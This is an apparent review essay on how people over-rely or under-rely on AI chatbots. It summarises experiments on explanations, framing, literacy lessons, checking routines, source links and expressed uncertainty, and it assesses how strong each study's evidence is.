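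Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had university students look at slides of Fort Sill, an American army base, and say whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while an automated aid advised them. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve it, which is a reason for caution when explaining chatbots to users.

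Someone who sees an unexplained mistake can't tell whether it was a rare exception or a sign that the aid is useless. An explanation makes the mistake look like an exception, which reduces under-reliance if the aid is good and increases over-reliance if it is bad. To improve discrimination, the explanation also has to help people recognise when the aid is likely to fail. Learning that an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for soldiers would have helped the students if they then looked for shadows on each slide, but otherwise it would only have reassured them.

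Other information about a system can have a similar effect. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave people four types of information about a machine-learning system, and all four increased their trust in its recommendations.

### Explaining a writing assistant

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether understanding how an AI writing assistant works helps people catch its mistakes. They recruited 48 people who said they knew little about such tools and showed each of them one of two videos, chosen at random. A four-minute video explained how to use the assistant. A nine-minute video also explained that a language model generates several suggestions from the text so far, that the program filters them, and that any instructions from the user affect what the model generates.

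Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had set it to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

Of the people who saw the longer video, 79% correctly answered whether the program filtered the model's suggestions, compared with 21% of those who saw the shorter one. But their finished letters contained more language errors. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, so a letter from the longer-video group would have more errors than one from the shorter-video group about two times in three. The shorter-video group's letters had about five errors per 300 words, and an effect of this size would add roughly two more.

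People who saw the longer video also seemed to accept more of the planted mistakes. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6% contained one, compared with 14.6% in the other group, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .084). Choosing suggestions at random would have given about 40%, so both groups avoided many of the mistakes.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. People who had seen the longer video did rate it as easier to use, but the difference did not meet the stricter cut-off the researchers set because they were comparing several ratings. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates. As another possible explanation, Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who understood the assistant paid more attention to what its suggestions said than to their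 spelling.

With only 24 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1, which would hardly matter, to about 1.25, which would be very large. A pilot study with eight people found the opposite effect, with mistakes in 22% of the suggestions accepted after the shorter video and 11% of those accepted after the longer one. A larger study could easily find a much smaller effect, or none.

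The group that saw the shorter video also had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the group that saw the longer one (10 of 24). When Rismani and colleagues adjusted for this, the longer video's effect on the number of planted mistakes accepted per word was no longer significant (p = .073). They did not report the same adjustment for errors in the finished letters. Native language may matter more there, because those errors include ones the writers made themselves.

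The longer video may also have tired people. Everyone who saw the shorter video rejected the statement that the assistant "does not rely on AI", but five of the 24 who saw the longer one did not. Rismani and colleagues think the five misread the question, perhaps partly because of the longer video. Someone tired enough to miss the word "not" in a question could also miss a grammatical error in a suggestion. A fairer comparison would have given the shorter-video group five more minutes of video about something else.

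The biggest problem in applying this result to chatbots is the kind of error the experiment used. Rismani and colleagues chose spelling and grammar mistakes because they are clear and easy to fix. But people can spot them without any theory of how the assistant works, and language models rarely make them. Someone who knew how rare they are would sensibly check a suggestion's facts before its grammar, and the experiment would have counted that as poor checking. Participants were writing about their own lives, so a suggestion that credited them with a degree they didn't have would have been a better test.

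The longer video also taught little that could help anyone find an error. The researchers' outline of its contents does not mention mistakes. One question asked whether the assistant suggests likely continuations of the last sentence, which is close to the autocomplete theory. Of the people who saw only the shorter video, 75% already answered this correctly, compared with 92% of those who saw the longer one. That difference could be due to chance. The longer video did clearly teach people about the filter and where the user's instructions went. The experiment shows that people can learn how a system works without getting better at catching its mistakes, but it is weak evidence that learning this makes them worse at it.

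### Presenting chatbots as machines, tools or companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues tried to change what people thought language models were. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes and included the same short account of how models learn from data. The machine video then explained how a model generates text, the tool video covered the tasks a model is good for, and the companion video presented a model as a social partner with its own intentions.

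Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The companion video strengthened the person theory. People who saw it gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably weaken the theory.

People who saw the machine video were more confident than those who saw no video that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70), and they felt more positive about such models (4.98 against 4.48). Trust in what the models produce was lowest among people who saw the companion video (4.31) and highest among those who saw the tool video (4.77). A campaign against treating chatbots as people could therefore weaken the person theory without making anyone more sceptical of the chatbots' answers.

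In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight factual questions with two options each, and before each one they read an answer of about 100 words from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, and half of both the right and wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one version of an answer stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there was completely banned.

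The companion video again changed beliefs, but none of the videos clearly changed how often people agreed with Theta overall. People agreed 75.8% of the time with no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video.

The companion video may have had two effects that cancelled out. In the first experiment, it raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point, and Colombatto and colleagues had found that beliefs about intelligence and beliefs about feelings had opposite associations with taking advice. The task also left little room for beliefs to affect whether participants took Theta's advice, because the questions were obscure and most participants had little else to go on.

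The machine video did make people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. Those who had seen it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all four groups. They agreed with consistent answers about as often as everyone else, so the video had not made them more suspicious in general. The autocomplete theory may explain this, because someone who thinks of the chatbot as a machine that generates likely text has less reason to assume that its sentences will be consistent with each other. The effect was small, though. Each person saw only four self-contradictory answers, so a gap of five percentage points means that every five people agreed with about one fewer answer in total.

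Accepting fewer of these answers was not necessarily an improvement, because Theta's verdict was right in half of them. A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong but not which one, so the sensible response is to check the answer against another source. Chen and colleagues measured whether people agreed with Theta but not whether they checked its answers. They also did not report each video's effect on agreement separately for right and wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the machine video reduced over-reliance, increased under-reliance or both.

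Participants were poor at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They agreed with about 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones (p = .056), which gives a d′ of about −0.3. Chen and colleagues suggest that some wrong answers matched mistaken beliefs people already held. A video about how language models generate text could not have corrected those beliefs.

Using the chatbot also seems to have lowered people's ratings of language models' cognitive capacities. Among those who saw the companion video, people who had already answered questions with Theta's help rated these capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for people who had not used it yet. The difference was similar in the tool group, at 4.79 compared with 5.33. Seeing eight of Theta's answers, half of them self-contradictory, seems to have changed these beliefs about as much as a video had, although the effect was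 not clear across all the groups together.

### A text for school pupils

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested the kind of text a teacher might hand out. In October 2024, 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school read about ChatGPT before using its answers to maths puzzles. Seventeen read a short introduction to what ChatGPT can do, and the other 19 read the same introduction followed by an explanation of how it works and goes wrong.

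This explanation started with the sentence "The dog is ___". Readers know that "furry" is more likely to come next than "bottle", and the text explained that ChatGPT also works out which words are likely to come next. It then gave advice on writing prompts, showed screenshots of mistakes and invented facts, and ended with tips on using ChatGPT wisely. Pupils spent about four minutes reading it.

Each pupil then saw eight puzzles with real ChatGPT answers, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each answer. Puppart and Aru reported the acceptance and rejection rates below. The d′ values were calculated separately, using those group averages.

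| | Introduction only | Introduction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 56% | 49% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19% | 37% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The drop in over-reliance was not significant, but the rise in under-reliance was (p = .025). With so few pupils, the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the explanation helped pupils tell right answers from wrong ones. If these rates held in ordinary use and ChatGPT were wrong only 10% of the time, pupils who had read the explanation would make the right decision on about 62 of every 100 answers, compared with about 77 for the others.

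Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply made pupils distrust ChatGPT, because general distrust should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall by seven percentage points, and a study this small could fail to detect a real fall of that size. The results are therefore consistent with the text making pupils more reluctant to accept any answer. If anything, the method favoured the text, because the researchers excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds reading it.

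Some of the apparent under-reliance may come from the wording of the question, "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?" A pupil who had solved a puzzle alone and reached the same answer as ChatGPT could truthfully say no, and the researchers would count this as rejecting a right answer. The explanation may have encouraged such replies, because it ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a replacement for thinking".

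The text may also explain why discrimination did not improve. It warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes in maths and logic, but every puzzle involved one or the other, so the warning applied equally to right and wrong answers. It also told pupils that ChatGPT's errors can seem unpredictable, since it may explain quantum physics well and then fail at a simple logic problem. This gave pupils a reason to be more careful in general but didn't help them decide which answers to doubt.

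Pupils could not follow most of the tips either. One tip was to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, but pupils saw only a screenshot of its answer. Another was to verify facts in other sources, but a puzzle about people's ages or the weights of objects contains no facts to look up.

A more useful tip would have been to put ChatGPT's numbers back into the puzzle. In one puzzle, an old scale gave readings for five objects weighed in pairs, and pupils had to find the heaviest. ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. In another, four girls were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but ChatGPT's working at one point gave one girl's age as six. Twenty-one pupils accepted that answer. With a reason to read the working and compare it with the puzzle, pupils could have noticed these errors without any theory of language models. Suresh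 and colleagues similarly concluded that maths and logic skills may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning when people work with a system's recommendations.

Telling pupils to slow down might not have been enough. Those who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (r = −0.41), but those who took longer over its right answers also rejected more of them (r = 0.35). Pupils may have hesitated because they already doubted an answer, or the extra time may have given them more chance to find something to doubt.

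### Two texts that reduced over-reliance

Short texts have reduced over-reliance in at least two earlier experiments, which Puppart and Aru describe. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), C.-W. Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data, and over-reliance fell significantly. In *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI* (2023), Morrill and Noetel gave people a text that took about five minutes to read. Both over-reliance and under-reliance fell, so the text did more than make people cautious.

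Morrill and Noetel's text took about as long to read as the Estonian one, so length does not explain why these experiments succeeded and the Estonian experiment did not. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they already know. Morrill and Noetel also studied university students, while Puppart and Aru studied school pupils. The Estonian experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

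The content of the warning may matter too. Chiang and Yin told people where to expect errors. Someone who knows that a system does badly on unfamiliar cases can rely on it less for those cases and still use it for the rest. The Estonian text didn't help pupils tell which puzzles the chatbot was more likely to get wrong. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, systems and participants.

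Giving chatbot users a warning like Chiang and Yin's is harder because users can't see what text the model learned from. But they can still be told to expect more errors about a local by-law than about a famous novel.

Puppart and Aru also cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues on how clinicians chose treatments. Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar". This fits the idea that knowledge protects people from over-reliance, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their experience with the illness. Also, choosing the treatment an AI recommends is a mistake only when the recommendation is wrong.

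### What an explanation should contain

Knowing where errors are likely does not always lead to better decisions. To reduce over-reliance, researchers had used software to find the kinds of question that a language model often gets wrong, then taught users these patterns. The results were disappointing, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigated why. It found that such patterns did exist in two sets of questions. Teaching them helped users predict when the model was likely to be wrong, but it did not make the user and the model more accurate as a team.

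One likely reason is that expecting an error is different from being able to correct it. A student who suspects that a reference is wrong still has to find out whether it is and, if so, what to use instead. An explanation should therefore tell users where errors are likely and what to do about them, as well as how the chatbot works. For students who use a chatbot without web search to find references, it might read like this:

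| What to explain | Possible wording | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| How the chatbot works | "It writes a reference from patterns in text, without looking it up, so it can invent one." | Students see why asking the chatbot to confirm the reference is not a check. |
| Where errors are likely | "It is more likely to get little-known works wrong than famous ones." | Students spend their time on the references most likely to be wrong. |
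| What to do | "Find the title in the library catalogue, and check the author and year. Then find the passage that supports your point." | Students can catch both invented references and real ones that don't support the claim. |

The explanation should match the product and the task. If the chatbot searches the web, the explanation should cover outdated pages and unsupported claims. If users bring it maths puzzles, the advice should be to check its answer by putting it back into the puzzle. An explanation that covers every product and task is likely to end up like the Estonian text, which is true but gives readers little to act on.

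Explanations of how a chatbot works take time, and in several of these experiments they were associated with more trust or a more favourable view of the system, so there is a case for leaving them out. Rismani and colleagues suggest that designers could put less effort into describing the system in depth and more into features that show the quality of a suggestion or prompt users to reflect. But a list of typical errors alone can't cover every situation and may go out of date when the product changes. A student who knows that a chatbot can generate a reference without looking it up can work out that it can do the same with a quotation or a page number. One or two sentences of explanation are probably enough for this, provided that they lead to something the student can do.

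Researchers have tested this advice only in parts. Chiang and Yin's result supports telling people where errors are likely, but their system was not a chatbot. The study of failure patterns used language models, but teaching people the patterns improved their predictions without improving the team's accuracy. The Estonian text included all three kinds of content, but its warning covered every puzzle and pupils could not follow most of its tips. None of these experiments compared people given only an account of how a chatbot works with people given the full explanation, while letting both groups check the chatbot's factual claims however they liked. It is reasonable to infer from where simpler explanations failed that the full one would help, but this has not been proven. Readers may also need practice before they use the explanation. Clerc and colleagues (2026) report better results from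 a two-hour lesson that taught pupils a procedure as well as facts about AI.

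## Practising how to check answers

A student can know that chatbots invent references and still not know how to check one. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. Most (81%) had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, so telling them that chatbots make mistakes would teach them little.

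Schools often warn students about chatbots' errors without teaching them how to check answers. Washington state's guidance, for example, urges students to "critically evaluate" chatbots' answers for bias. An essay in Education Week (2024) compares this to telling learner drivers to be careful without teaching them to signal and check their blind spots. The essay also criticises the advice to doubt anything that "sounds fishy", because students often know too little about a subject to recognise what does.

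### Learning from an aid's failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared only warning people that an automated aid could fail with also letting them experience some failures. Engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, helped by an aid that raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the other half.

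When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When it missed another, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group seems to have learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

The training did not help when the aid failed in a different way, by giving a wrong diagnosis. In those cases 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. There were only about ten students in each group, so these figures are rough. But if practice with chatbots is equally specific, a student who has learned to spot invented references may still accept a real one that doesn't support the claim. Exercises should therefore include both kinds of faulty reference.

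Automation bias is the tendency to miss problems that an automated aid misses and to follow its wrong advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on such aids, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias. The results for wrong diagnoses fit this conclusion, but those for missed faults suggest that training can at least make some errors rarer.

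### A two-hour workshop

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc and colleagues tested a workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong, then discussed common problems in chatbots' answers. In small groups, they started with a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, and tried it. If the answer fell short, they revised the prompt or continued the conversation.

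Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to work on six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the suggested prompts were underspecified, meaning they left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted underspecified prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
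| Accepted well-specified prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group rejected more of the underspecified prompts, but it isn't clear that they had become better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Their average d′ for prompts was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .150). The increase in follow-up questions was clearer. Workshop pupils who asked more of them also tended to write better answers, a link not found in the other group. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have helped pupils act on problems they noticed.

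Despite these changes in behaviour, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI, on matters such as trust and usefulness, barely changed after the workshop. The questionnaire did not cover how chatbots work, so the workshop may still have changed pupils' folk theories.

The study has several weaknesses. School timetables, rather than random assignment, decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The comparison group had no alternative lesson, so the results can't separate the effect of practice from that of explanation.

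Clerc and colleagues also excluded checking facts against outside sources from the study. A pupil could ask an excellent follow-up question and then believe a fabricated reply. The workshop looks more promising than the text-only lesson that Puppart and Aru tested, but it has not been shown to reduce over-reliance.

To find out what practice adds, researchers need to vary the amount of practice within the same lesson. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) did this in an introductory programming course. It randomly assigned students to a brief reminder, a reading with worked examples, an exercise in choosing the parts of a good prompt, or an exercise in choosing the parts and then writing the prompt, with automated feedback. About six weeks later, students could take a test on paper, without AI. The study was about using prompts to learn, but the same design would suit lessons on checking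 answers.

### Short materials for health questions

Very short lessons can lead people to say they will be more selective about what they ask. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 592 Australian ChatGPT users who had no university education. One group watched an animation about using ChatGPT for health questions, another viewed seven images with the same content, and a control group saw an infographic about healthy eating.

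Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). Some questions were general, such as what gout is, and others required clinical judgement, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for gout. For these riskier questions, the average rating was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. For the general questions, all three groups averaged about 3.9.

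The materials also lowered trust in ChatGPT, which was 3.17 in the control group, 2.84 after the images and 2.58 after the animation. People who saw the materials were still as willing as the control group to ask the general questions.

However, Ayre and colleagues measured intentions straight after the lesson. The images included examples of questions to try or avoid, so participants may simply have been repeating what they had just learned. The animation may also have done better because its viewers had to stay on the page for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, while everyone else had to stay for only one minute.

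Choosing which questions to ask is also different from checking the answers. The trial's public web page, *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?* from the Sydney Health Literacy Lab, covers both. It warns that ChatGPT may cite real references that don't answer the question, and tells users to check any links. The trial did not test whether people checked the links.

### Chatbots that tell and chatbots that ask

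A chatbot could also coach people while they use it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab (2025) studied whether people learn to spot fake news by discussing it with a chatbot. They followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines and images were real, discussed them with a chatbot that presented evidence for the right verdict, and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot.

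Participants were 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot than before. But when they judged new items alone at the end of the session, their accuracy was 15 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, mostly because they missed more fakes. About a quarter came to feel the chatbot was teaching them, so students' impressions of their progress may be misleading.

The decline is weaker evidence of lost skill than it sounds. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 7 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. After the conversations, participants may have been tired or briefly dependent on the chatbot. The study also had no group that judged the news without a chatbot throughout, so we don't know whether accuracy would have fallen anyway.

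Before the study, the researchers had also removed news items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants had good reason to follow it. The study therefore tested whether people learned to recognise fake news, not whether they could catch a chatbot's mistakes.

Rani and colleagues also found that participants whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (r = 0.29). Danry told MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, that chatbots that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to chatbots that asked or told. Guiding questions were even more strongly correlated with accuracy *before* the conversations (r = 0.46), so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

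A randomised trial gives less reason for optimism about chatbots that ask questions. In *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 261 people searched for the answer to a health question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group also saw an AI summary that the researchers had set to give the wrong answer. A third group had both, plus a chatbot that asked questions and suggested ways to evaluate sources without giving the answer.

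| | Search results only | With wrong summary | With wrong summary and coaching chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one search result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The nine-point gain from adding the coach could easily be due to chance. People spent an average of three minutes talking to it, and most then opened no search results. Some said it made them think, but others wanted an answer. One complained, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Across the trial, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. Part of that gap arises because the group shown no wrong summary also opened results most often. Still, a coach may defeat its own purpose if it leaves people less time to look at sources.

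### A checking routine

The research so far suggests teaching a short procedure that gets people to a source quickly:

1. Pick the claim on which the decision rests.
2. Decide what would show it to be false or unsupported.
3. Consult a source that does not depend on the answer.
4. Stop when further checking would cost more than it is likely to save.

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot whether pupils should use chatbots to check the news, and the chatbot advises against it. It says that in an MIT study of 67 people, those who used a chatbot for four weeks became 15 percentage points worse at spotting fake news than those who did not. The answer links to the paper by Rani and colleagues, and the link works.

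**Picking the claim.** The teacher's decision depends on the comparison with people who did not use a chatbot, because that comparison suggests the chatbot caused the decline. It would hardly matter if the study had 76 participants instead of 67. People have to choose which claims to check, because there are so many. In research that Yazan and colleagues cite, 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contained claims worth checking. None of the experiments described here taught people to pick the decisive claim, so this advice is based on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

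Before opening the paper, the teacher decides what would count against the claim, and notes that it fails if every participant used the chatbot. Without this step, the teacher might see "67", "month-long" and "15.3%" in the paper's summary and conclude that the answer was right.

The evidence for this step is indirect. In the trial by Bink and colleagues, "yes" results were about twice as common as "no" results, but they received 97% of the first clicks on results that gave only one of those answers. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the data needed to disprove it. People also need to recognise when the information they find counts against the answer. Neither study tested whether it helps to decide in advance what would count against it.

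**Consulting the source.** The teacher opens the paper, searches for a control group, and finds in the limitations section that the study had no group without AI. The study is real and includes the 15-point figure, but not the comparison in the chatbot's answer. The figure compares the same people at the end of two different sessions.

Asking the chatbot whether there was a control group would not be an independent check, and a news article might not settle the question either. MIT News describes the 15-point fall as a change from before the study started, but the paper measures it from the end of the first session, after people had used the chatbot. The paper is the best source for what the study found. To learn whether chatbots harm pupils' judgement, the teacher would need other studies, preferably with a control group.

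This step has the most experimental support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or an AI explanation of whether the answer was supported. People given the passages worked faster than those given the full document and did about as well. The AI explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate. This suggests that the teacher would do better to search the paper for the relevant passage than to ask for another summary.

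Studies of web pages also support practising this step. Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it or its claims. According to an essay in Education Week (2023) by a researcher who studies it, pupils in Nebraska whose teachers taught lateral reading nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices, compared with pupils in regular classes. Two lesson plans teach similar checks for AI output, though neither is a trial. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* applies lateral reading to chatbots in a 60-minute lesson, and Common Sense's *How to SIFT with AI* has students trace claims in an AI-written article to their original sources.

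In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, consulting a second AI predicted accuracy, but web search did not. The teacher, however, already knows which document can show whether the claim is true.

**When to stop checking.** A policy that will affect a whole class justifies the few minutes it takes to find the limitations section. Reading further studies for an evening is worthwhile only if they could change the policy. If the teacher just wanted a striking fact to open a lesson, leaving the claim out would be quicker than checking it.

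This step follows from the rule that a check should be worth the effort it takes, but none of these experiments taught people when to stop. Many users already consider the stakes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of respondents said that important or high-stakes subjects led them to double-check. One person the researchers interviewed also considered time, saying she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush. Stopping early can be sensible, but it leaves the claim unchecked, and the teacher should not pass it on as fact.

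## Sources, uncertainty and warnings shown with an answer

A checking routine works only if the user remembers to start it. Designers can also put a signal beside every answer, such as links to sources, an expression of doubt or a warning. The signal helps users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between the two, or if it leads users to other information that does, such as a source or their own knowledge.

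### Explanations and links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two signals that many chatbots provide: explanations (details that support the answer) and links to sources. They gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions with two options each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta, a fictitious chatbot that Chen and colleagues later reused, answered each question. Half of the answers were wrong, half had an explanation and half had three links, in every combination. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search elsewhere. The d′ values below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

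| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 68.2% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

Two of the d′ values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

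Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Without links, an explanation multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.8 (p = .002). It also raised people's confidence by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, whether Theta was right or wrong. Links were more useful. Without an explanation, people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones when links were shown, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = .002).

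Links alone best helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they would not necessarily be best in daily use. If only 10% of answers were wrong, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would correctly accept or reject about 69 of every 100 answers with links alone and 74 with links and an explanation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they had not. This difference may arise because careful people open more links. Even after opening one, participants accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They also took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a link.

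In a preliminary study, asking the chatbot for more detail rarely changed people's answers. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 attempts, although their confidence rose in 19.

Contradictions in an explanation can also alert readers to a wrong answer. One of Theta's explanations stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*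 varied consistency deliberately and found that the machine video made people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers.

### Links that do not support the answer

Theta's links were real and relevant, but a dead or irrelevant link could reassure people without giving them anything useful to read. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this by showing 4,927 Americans nine of Google's AI-generated search summaries, on subjects such as vaccines and gun control, and asking them to rate their trust in each on a seven-point scale. References raised trust by 0.09 points on average, and making one of them faulty did not significantly change trust (−0.02).

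This is weaker evidence against references than it sounds, because Li and Aral replaced only one reference in a summary, and someone who opened another would have found nothing wrong. They also measured trust, not whether people accepted wrong answers. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, since good links can help people who open them even if links of any quality can slightly reassure people who don't.

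People do seem to react to completely unrelated links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

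Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, but they did so for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. When they hovered over random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). Readers may therefore be able to notice a link to the wrong subject just by glancing at the address, though this would not tell them whether a page on the right subject supports the claim.

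People who hold the look-up theory may take a link as a record of where the answer came from. One participant in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study thought a citation implied that the information "came from this source". That would have been wrong in both experiments where the researchers chose the links. Kim and colleagues took Theta's explanations from ChatGPT and its links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Ding and colleagues searched the web for pages related to an answer that ChatGPT had already written.

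Kim and colleagues suggest drawing attention to sources by putting them above the explanation. Showing the relevant passage might help more, since *To Believe or Not To Believe* found that retrieved passages made checking faster.

Other users' ratings are a less promising signal. Li and Aral told some participants what percentage of users had found information on the topic helpful, but chose the percentage at random. Low percentages reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, more than twice the effect of adding references. A high rating could therefore make people trust a fabrication that earlier users had failed to notice.

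### Expressions of doubt

Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared answers with different opening phrases. People relied on 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The figure for "I would answer it's" was 68%, so "pretty sure" came across as a sign of doubt. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each rests on only about 25 judgements.

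Kim also led an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), in which 404 people answered eight medical questions with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine that got half of them wrong. One group saw some answers that expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and another saw impersonal versions, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

| | No doubt expressed | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
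|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less often and answered significantly more accurately. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the average agreement and accuracy rates imply that over-reliance fell from about 67% to 52%, while under-reliance hardly changed. These estimates are rough because the published averages adjust for differences between people and questions.

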